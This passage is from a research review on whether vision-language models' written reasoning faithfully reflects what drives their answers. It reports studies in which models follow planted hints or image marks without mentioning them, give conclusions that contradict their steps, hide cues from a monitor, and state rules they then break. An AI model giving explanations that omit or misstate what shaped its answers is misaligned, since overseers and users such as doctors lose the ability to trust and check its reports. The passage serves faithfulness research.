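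The visual effect is a better check. On V\* Bench it grew from −1.64 to −3.66 points. The larger effect is statistically significant, but it comes from only seven questions, all of which went from right to wrong. The effect was −3.14 points with noise in place of the crops and −2.62 with masked objects, neither significant. On HR-Bench the average visual effects were −0.63 and −1.66 points, also not significant. The textual effect on V\* Bench grew from −8.20 to −17.80 points. The new model seems to depend somewhat more on its crops and much more on its text.

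Across models and tasks, the researchers found no consistent relation between their measures of faithfulness and accuracy. On HR-Bench 4K, for example, the new model's crops were sufficient more often than those of DeepEyes (51.39% against 44.12%), but its accuracy was lower (72.35% against 76.25%). This is unsurprising if models can often answer from the full image alone. Developers therefore can't count on getting faithful models by selecting for accuracy.

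### Answer inertia

Corrupting a chain shows whether the model would follow different steps. It doesn't show when the model settled on its answer in the ordinary case. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families. After each step of a chain, they added the word "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option. If r₁,…,rₜ are the steps so far, the confidence at step t is

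Pₜ = p(correct answer | I, q, r₁,…,rₜ),

with P₀ measured before any steps. For chains that ended in a wrong answer, they also tracked the probability of that answer.

The models often favoured their final answer before the chain began or within its first few steps. Later steps mostly made them more confident in that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this answer inertia. For instance, a model that has mistaken the chair for the tray would tend to become surer of its answer as it describes the chair.

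Some of the pattern follows from sorting the chains by whether their final answer is right, because in a chain that ends in a wrong answer, the probability of that answer has to be high by the end. The informative finding is how early the right and wrong chains separate. An early decision may still be justified, because the first step may contain the one observation that settles the question.

The researchers compared models trained to follow instructions with models trained to reason in several steps. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models became steadily more accurate as they received more of their own reasoning chain, while the instruction-tuned versions' accuracy hardly changed. On ScienceQA, most models were already accurate near the start of the chain, much like the text-only model on easy science questions.

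To measure how often the chain corrects an answer, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues defined

net gain = (wrong answers corrected / answers wrong at first) − (right answers spoiled / answers right at first).

If a model starts with 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, then corrects 15 of the wrong ones and changes 4 of the right ones to wrong, its net gain is 15/60 − 4/40 = 0.15. The reasoning-trained models had larger net gains overall, especially in the Qwen3-VL family.

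MathVerse presents each problem in several versions, ranging from a full written description to one where even the question appears only in the picture. The net gain of the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models was highest with the full description and fell as more information moved into the picture, so their steps seem better at correcting mistakes about text than mistakes about images. The InternVL3.5 reasoning models didn't show this decline, so training a model to reason doesn't always cause it.

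Inertia is weaker evidence of an unfaithful chain than an intervention that fails to change the answer. If a model would have given the same answer without its last four steps, it may have ignored them, or they may have added support for a conclusion it had already reached. Distinguishing these cases would require changing the later steps to support a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

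### Steps that contradict the answer

Sometimes the answer contradicts the steps, so no intervention is necessary. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were mostly about simple spatial relations and counting.

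The first test replaced each model's reasoning steps with a line saying that this should be the final answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy fell in 12 cases, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 percentage points and the largest rise was 6.15. All five models had learned to write out their reasoning, but they could mostly answer these questions without it.

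Zhao and colleagues then started each chain with a false statement and let the model continue. In one example, the inserted statement identifies the wrong side of an object as the one facing the camera. The model's reasoning ends with the same error, but its final answer is correct. The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to compare each chain's conclusion with the final answer, and found many such contradictions. The verdicts of two other judge models matched Qwen3-32B's in about 90% of cases.

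Accuracy fell substantially for most models when their reasoning began with a false statement, but some were affected little. These models' answers also contradicted their steps most often, even when no false statement was inserted. SpaceR tended to keep the right answer when its initial confidence in that answer was high, while Vision-R1 more often followed the false reasoning to a wrong answer. This makes SpaceR more useful to someone who only needs the answer, though Vision-R1's explanation is more useful for understanding where an answer came from.

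Zhao and colleagues also trained their own models and tested them at intervals during training. Accuracy generally rose, while the share of answers that agreed with the steps fell. This fits the reward, which gave full credit for a correct answer in the right format and nothing extra for reasoning that supported it. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

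The model stayed consistent when it was rewarded only for correct answers that agreed with its steps. But when this reward was combined with training examples that contained both true and false hints, the model didn't learn to tell the two apart. It learned to do well on examples with true hints, where following the hint gave a right answer and matching steps.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy after a false start, and their answers agreed with their steps much more often. Training models to reason about images therefore does not inevitably produce contradictions. But the false-start tests differed, because the researchers could place false text directly in the open models' reasoning and could only instruct the closed models, in the prompt, to begin with it. A closed model may have treated the text as someone else's claim and so been more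 likely to dispute it.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured consistency, not faithfulness in the full sense. A contradiction between the stated conclusion and the answer is strong evidence that the conclusion didn't determine the answer, while agreement is weaker evidence that it did.

### Following the steps or deferring to inserted text

When a model changes its answer after someone edits its steps, it may have reasoned from the edited steps, or it may have deferred to them as it might to any confident statement it is given. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using questions about X-rays and other scans.

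Another language model changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning and recorded the answer the new version implied. It might, for instance, change the description of a heart from enlarged to normal. Bhowal and colleagues then presented the same edited text in two ways. In one, they put it in the prompt, labelled "Evidence", and told the model to base its answer only on that. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model only had to write the answer.

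| Model | Gave the implied answer, text labelled as evidence | Gave the implied answer, text in place of its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The models followed the labelled text less often, the opposite of what one would expect if they were only obeying the instruction to trust the evidence. For LLaVA-Med, the method of delivery changed the result entirely, and a researcher who used only the prompt would conclude that the model mostly ignores its reasoning. The closed models in the previous comparison also received their false start through the prompt, so their results call for caution.

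Several controls narrow down why the answers changed with the labelled text:

| Condition | LLaVA-Med, answers changed | MedGemma, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same clinical facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| One detail changed | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| One detail changed, no instruction to trust the text | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| One detail changed, image replaced by a grey square | 38.7% | 68.3% |

Rewording alone changed few answers, so the content of the edits mattered, not just the new wording. Removing the instruction to trust the text made no significant difference to LLaVA-Med but reduced the share of MedGemma's answers that changed by 9 percentage points. About a sixth of MedGemma's apparent use of the text was therefore due to the instruction. Replacing the image with a grey square made both models' answers change more often, so the real image must have kept some answers from changing.

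Bhowal and colleagues also varied the label while keeping the text identical and leaving out the instruction to trust it. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often for "a senior radiologist's note" (46.1%) than for "a medical student's note" (42.5%), a small sign of deference to authority. LLaVA-Med changed its answer about equally often for these two labels, but it changed only 18.4% of its answers when the label was "your own earlier finding", compared with 38.0% for "evidence". Labeling text as the model's own is evidently a poor substitute for inserting it into the model's reasoning.

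These controls separate the effect of the content from the effects of instructions and labels, but they are less good at separating reasoning from copying. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, and for a question like "Is the heart enlarged?", a sentence such as "The heart looks normal" already contains the answer. The model could copy the answer from an edited sentence like this without inferring anything. Checking whether the model switches to the answer implied by the edit doesn't help much, because a yes/no question has only one other answer.

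The same doubt applies to the textual effects for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, since GPT-4o wrote mistakes that pointed to a wrong option. The TV question is better evidence of reasoning, because the edit changed a number early in the chain and the model had to redo the multiplication to get 6%. An equivalent test for the tray would be to change step 3 so that the chain describes a plastic bottle beside the cup, without mentioning plastic, and see whether the model infers the material.

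## Whether the explanation names what influenced the answer

Changing a model's written steps can show whether its answer depends on them, but not whether they give the real reasons for it. Suppose a model says the tray in the earlier photograph is made of wood because it has a visible grain. One check is to edit the photograph so that the tray is smooth and white, then ask again. If the model still answers "wood", the grain may not have mattered. Another check is to leave the tray unchanged and write "plastic" in a corner. If the answer changes to "plastic" and the new explanation mentions only the tray's shape, that explanation leaves out the word that changed the answer.

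Editing the grain can show that a stated reason had no effect on the answer, and adding the word can reveal an influence that the explanation doesn't mention. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, its explanation may cite a grain that affected the answer but omit a caption that also affected it.

### Editing the feature that the explanation cites

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the editing test. It works as follows:

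1. The software asks a vision-language model a question about an image, and then asks for the reason for its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual feature that the explanation presents as decisive and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. The vision-language model receives the edited image with the same question, and answers and explains again.

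A judge model then marks the new answer and the new explanation separately, giving each a 1 if it fits the edit and a 0 if it doesn't. The item's score is the product of the two marks, so it is 1 only if both fit.

In one case, a picture shows a ball on a tee and the question is which sport this is. The model answers "rugby" and cites the oval ball. The editor then replaces the ball with a round soccer ball. The model still answers "rugby" and cites an oval ball, so the item scores 0.

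Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge:

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation fits the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

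Even the best model failed about a third of the time. Answers and explanations tended to fail together. If Llama's answers and explanations passed independently of each other, both would pass on about 30% of items (0.599 × 0.503), but both passed on 43.5%.

The scores also depend on the model that runs the test. For the scores in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the features, wrote the editing instructions and judged the results. With Qwen3-235B in those roles, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.555, while changing the image editor changed scores by at most 0.03. Ding and colleagues think a stronger language model writes better edits and recommend using one. But they also replaced the judge, so the drop could also come from Qwen3-235B judging more strictly, or from Gemini 2.5 Pro being lenient towards a model of its own family.

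All the explanations were written after the answer. This is still a fair test, because such explanations can correctly name the feature that led to the answer. The test doesn't show how well a chain of thought written before the answer would do.

### What a pass or a fail can hide

The error in the rugby case has at least two possible causes. The model may have recognised the sport from something else, such as the players' clothes, and cited the ball because people usually do. Or the rest of the scene may have led it to perceive an oval ball that wasn't there, in which case its explanation would be false of the picture but faithful, like the earlier one about the bakery's lights. Asking the model separately what shape the ball is would help to tell these apart.

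The judge's instructions also treat an unchanged answer as a sign of failure, which is unfair to a model that had several good reasons for its answer but mentioned only one.

A pass can also mislead, because an edit may change more than the feature the explanation cited. Suppose a model is asked what decade a street photograph comes from. It answers "1950s" and cites the "rocket" styling of the car in front. The editing instruction replaces every car in the street with one from the late 1990s. The model then answers "1990s" and passes, but any model that dates photographs by their cars would have done the same, whether or not the styling influenced its first answer. The prompt for writing edits encourages this mistake. It specifies a change to a single element, but one of its examples replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello and also changes the firefighter from a man to a woman.

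A new version of the test, described in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), fixes some of these problems. It adds software that finds the target object and compares the two images. An edit must change more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and less than 30% of those outside it. An item is excluded from the scores if its edit fails this check twice. An unchanged answer can now pass if the rest of the picture still supports it and the new explanation doesn't rely on what the editor removed. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still answer "car" when the headlights are gone.

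The 2026 benchmark has 300 questions, including some about driving and about spatial relations in three dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six did worst on the spatial questions, where Gemini scored 0.43. Answers generally fitted the edited pictures more often than explanations did. After the first edit, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers fitted the new picture but only 46% of its explanations did, so it sometimes changed its answer correctly but still cited something no longer in the picture.

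People mostly agree with the automatic scores. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

Accepting unchanged answers makes the test fairer but also makes it a weaker check on the original explanation. Suppose a model recognises a car from the road around it, but its explanation cites the headlights. When the headlights are removed, the model can still answer "car", cite the tyres and pass, although neither feature influenced its answer. In such cases the score shows that the model described the edited picture correctly, which is closer to grounding than to faithfulness. Ding and colleagues treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

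*Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (Süss, 2026) reports more favourable results from edited images. Süss removed whole objects from pictures and asked seven models whether an image supported a given sentence. Faithfulness scores were generally high, though some explanations failed, and explanations were more faithful when the model answered before explaining. The scores aren't comparable with those of Ding and colleagues because the questions, edits and measures differ.

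### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Testing for omissions requires a known influence. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Coloured boxes in the image mark the two objects. Each cue came in a text version and an image version:

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
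|---|---|---|
| Hint | A sentence giving someone's opinion of the answer | A hint written on the picture |
| Mark | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Arrangement | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

They made two versions of every question, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. If a model does better on the helpful versions, the cue is influencing it. To rule out chance, let a be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the helpful cue, and b the number that it gets right only with the harmful one. The test statistic is

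χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

and values above about 3.84 count as significant. With a = 30 and b = 10, for example, it is 400/40 = 10. Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for mentions only where the cue had a significant effect and the model's answer had changed with it. GPT-4.1 read each chain of thought and decided whether it gave the cue as a reason, mentioned the cue but dismissed it, or left it out. Only giving it as a reason counted as faithful.

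Of the twelve models, the four that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) mentioned the cues far more often than the rest, which almost never did. The true difference may be larger, because o4-mini provides only a summary of its reasoning and Gemini had to repeat its reasoning in its final answer.

Even these four models mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text. They mentioned hints more often than marks, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. Following a hint is an acceptable reason for an answer, whereas it would be odd to say that one chose the desk because its box was thicker. Alternatively, a thick box may affect the answer without the model ever identifying the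 thickness as a separate fact, which would leave it nothing to report. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models didn't mention the cue more often either when the researchers first showed them 25 solved examples in which it always pointed to the right answer.

Some chains revealed the influence without mentioning it. In one, a model observes that the refrigerator looks smaller and more distant than the door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so a reader who knows nothing about the cue could treat them as a warning. But they were less common with cues in the image, which models also mentioned least.

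### Cues that were already in the pictures

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two sets of photographs in which the cue comes with the subject. In Waterbirds, a model has to say whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and some birds appear against the wrong background. These are the results for five of the twelve models:

| Model | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, wrong background | Chains giving the background as a reason |
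|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% | 62% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

Reinforcement learning loses its advantage on this measure. LLaVA-CoT, which learned from written examples of reasoning, mentioned the background most often, and QVQ did no better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has no special training in reasoning. Mentioning the background also did little to keep a model from being misled by it, since LLaVA-CoT got only 36% of the misleading pictures right.

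In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Most of the blond people are women, so a model might use gender as a shortcut. None of the models gave gender as a reason in more than 1% of cases, though many mentioned it in passing. This fits the idea that models cite only respectable reasons, but the evidence is weaker than for the added cues, because blond men and dark-haired women may differ from the other people in the dataset in more than gender. For example, if the blond men tended to have darker hair, models would do worse on them without using gender, and their explanations would be correct to leave it out.

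### A reader who doesn't know about the cue

Unlike a researcher who planted a hint, a user doesn't know what to look for in the explanation. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how much this matters, using maths problems in which the whole question was inside the image. They added a misleading hint in the text, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is B, and gave the model's reasoning to a second model that acted as a monitor. In one condition, they told the monitor that there might be a hint and asked whether it had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the model had relied mainly on the text or on the image.

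The monitor with information about the hints did fairly well on reasoning-trained models, because their explanations often mentioned the hints. The monitor without this information did worse, because the models' long explanations worked the hint into what looked like an ordinary analysis of the picture. The pattern was reversed for models trained only to follow instructions. Their short explanations mentioned hints less often but visibly contradicted the image more often. Reasoning training may therefore make a cue easier to find when someone is looking for it, but harder to find otherwise.

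Moving a hint from the text into the image usually made little difference to its influence or to how well the monitor could detect it. This suggests that the gap between text and image cues depends partly on what the cue is. A written sentence is probably easier to report than a thick line, even when it appears in an image.

### More disclosure, but no more resistance

It would be natural to expect a model that mentions misleading cues more often to be better at resisting them. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found a clear case where this was false. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured polygons and asked, for instance, what colour the eight-sided one was. A mark on the image could endorse a wrong option, and so could a sentence in the prompt. They kept the 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues, and compared the mark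 alone with the mark and the sentence together:

| What the model did | Misleading mark only | Misleading mark and text |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer and mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Chose it and mentioned no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Avoided it and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Avoided it and mentioned no cue | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text raised the number of errors from 44 to 49 but reduced the number of unmentioned errors from 40 to 6. Someone who counted only the unmentioned errors would think the model had improved a lot.

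The two results are compatible because the number of unmentioned errors depends on two things:

unmentioned errors = errors × share of errors that mention no cue.

The share fell from 40/44 to 6/49, far outweighing the small rise in errors. The added sentence pushed the model harder towards the wrong answer and also gave it something easy to mention.

When both cues were present, the explanations for wrong answers mentioned the mark only slightly more often than before. Of these 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the mark, five both and six neither. So 41 of the 49 left out the mark, compared with 40 of 44 before. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since the text might have been enough to cause the wrong answer without any further effect from the mark. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also did not check whether the model could identify the mark when asked, so the model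 may not have recognised it as a mark.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a text-only model's written steps can affect its answer even when they don't mention a cue that influenced it. Qwen's steps may likewise have affected its answers.

The results for other models and pictures vary. The photographs in this table come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the researchers changed the colour of an object in each one:

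| Pictures | Model | Scenes | Errors, mark only | Errors, mark and text | Unmentioned, mark only | Unmentioned, mark and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 49 or 50 |
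| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 23 |

On the polygons, three of the four models made more errors but fewer unmentioned ones. On the photographs, total errors and unmentioned errors both rose for every model. The same added sentence made Qwen2.5-VL's explanations much more open on the polygons, but most of its errors on the photographs went unexplained.

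A model can also mention a cue that it rejected. When the mark on the polygons was the only cue, Qwen3.5 mentioned it in 32 of 48 scenes and avoided the endorsed answer in 26 of those. Qwen2.5-VL had usually followed the cues it mentioned. Counting mentions without checking the answers would not distinguish these behaviours.

### Asking for disclosure

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried to reduce omissions with a prompt that asks the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes with both cues, the number of errors in which Qwen2.5-VL didn't mention the cues fell from six to zero, but its total errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

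When the misleading sentence said that it came from an earlier annotator and might be wrong, Qwen2.5-VL still made 43 errors in 49 polygon scenes, the same number as with the comparison cue. Errors in which the explanation did not mention the suggestion fell from 39 to five, so the model usually reported the suggestion but followed it anyway. Disclosure is still useful if someone reads the explanation, because a reader who learns that the answer came from an annotator's note can check the picture.

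Newer commercial models vary in the same way. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that small open models aren't the only ones that follow cues without mentioning them.

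### Chest X-rays

In medicine, an explanation that leaves out a cue that influenced the answer could lead a doctor to trust a diagnosis that the image doesn't support. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text and images of questions about chest X-rays. They scored six models' explanations on clinical fidelity, which concerns the medical content; causal attribution, which concerns whether the explanation names what influenced the answer; and confidence calibration, which concerns how sure the explanation sounds.

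To check the automatic scores, four radiologists rated explanations too. Agreement is given here as Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated:

| What was rated | Agreement between automatic scores and radiologists |
|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 |
| Confidence of tone | 0.091 |

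All three values lie within the range of agreement among the radiologists. This is reassuring for attribution, but for tone it means only that some radiologists barely agreed with each other, and Moll and colleagues advise caution about the tone score.

Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution, which is still poor, and open models scored 1.4%, although some open models answered just as accurately as the commercial ones. The two groups were much closer on clinical fidelity, at 36.1% and 31.7%, so the large gap is specific to naming what influenced the answer.

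Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did, which fits the results for everyday pictures. Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge an added cue and still give an explanation with little basis in the X-ray.

### Rules that models state for themselves

An explanation can also be a general rule, such as "I call an object red if at least half of it is red." Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested whether models follow such rules. They coloured in between 0% and 100% of each object in a set of black-and-white line drawings. They asked five models what share of an object has to be a colour for the object to count as that colour, and what colour the object in the picture was. A model that answers 50% to the first question should call an apple red when at least half of it is red, and white otherwise. Any threshold is acceptable,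 so the difficulty of the question can't explain a failure.

Some drawings showed an object in its usual colour, such as a red ant, and some in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry. Others were plain shapes, which have no usual colour. In one case, GPT-5-mini gives a threshold of 50%, describes the apple as mostly white, and answers "red". Misjudging the amount of red can't explain this, because by the model's own description and threshold the answer should be "white".

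Nemitz and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with strong colour associations. This rate seems to apply to the worst levels of colouring, since models nearly always followed their rules when a drawing was fully coloured or not coloured at all. Averaged over all levels, GPT-5-mini's answers differed from what its rule required by about 25 percentage points for objects in their usual colours and 12 points for shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with differences of 9 and 6 points.

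The rules mention the share of coloured pixels but leave out the object's usual colour, which clearly influenced the answers. Four of the five models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour in them, but they didn't do this for shapes.

The rules that models stated changed with the picture. For objects in their usual colours, Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of about 30% when the drawing had no colour and over 60% when it was fully coloured. The thresholds no longer shifted when models had to state them before seeing a picture. Models that can see the picture seem to partly make up a rule to suit it.

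The paper's subtitle overstates the results when it says that humans follow their rules. The 173 participants gave an average threshold of 60% when asked at the start, but their answers switched from white to the colour at about 33%. For drawings that were half coloured, only about 30% of their answers matched their stated thresholds. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers, but the research they cite puts the overestimate at 10% to 20%, which is probably too little to explain the whole gap. They also show that people are over 80% consistent with thresholds inferred from their answers, but this is expected because those thresholds were chosen to fit the answers.

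The effect of familiar objects is the better evidence that people and models differ. Nemitz and colleagues compared drawings with similar amounts of colour and found that models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. The difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 for the other four models. For people it was 2 points in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance.
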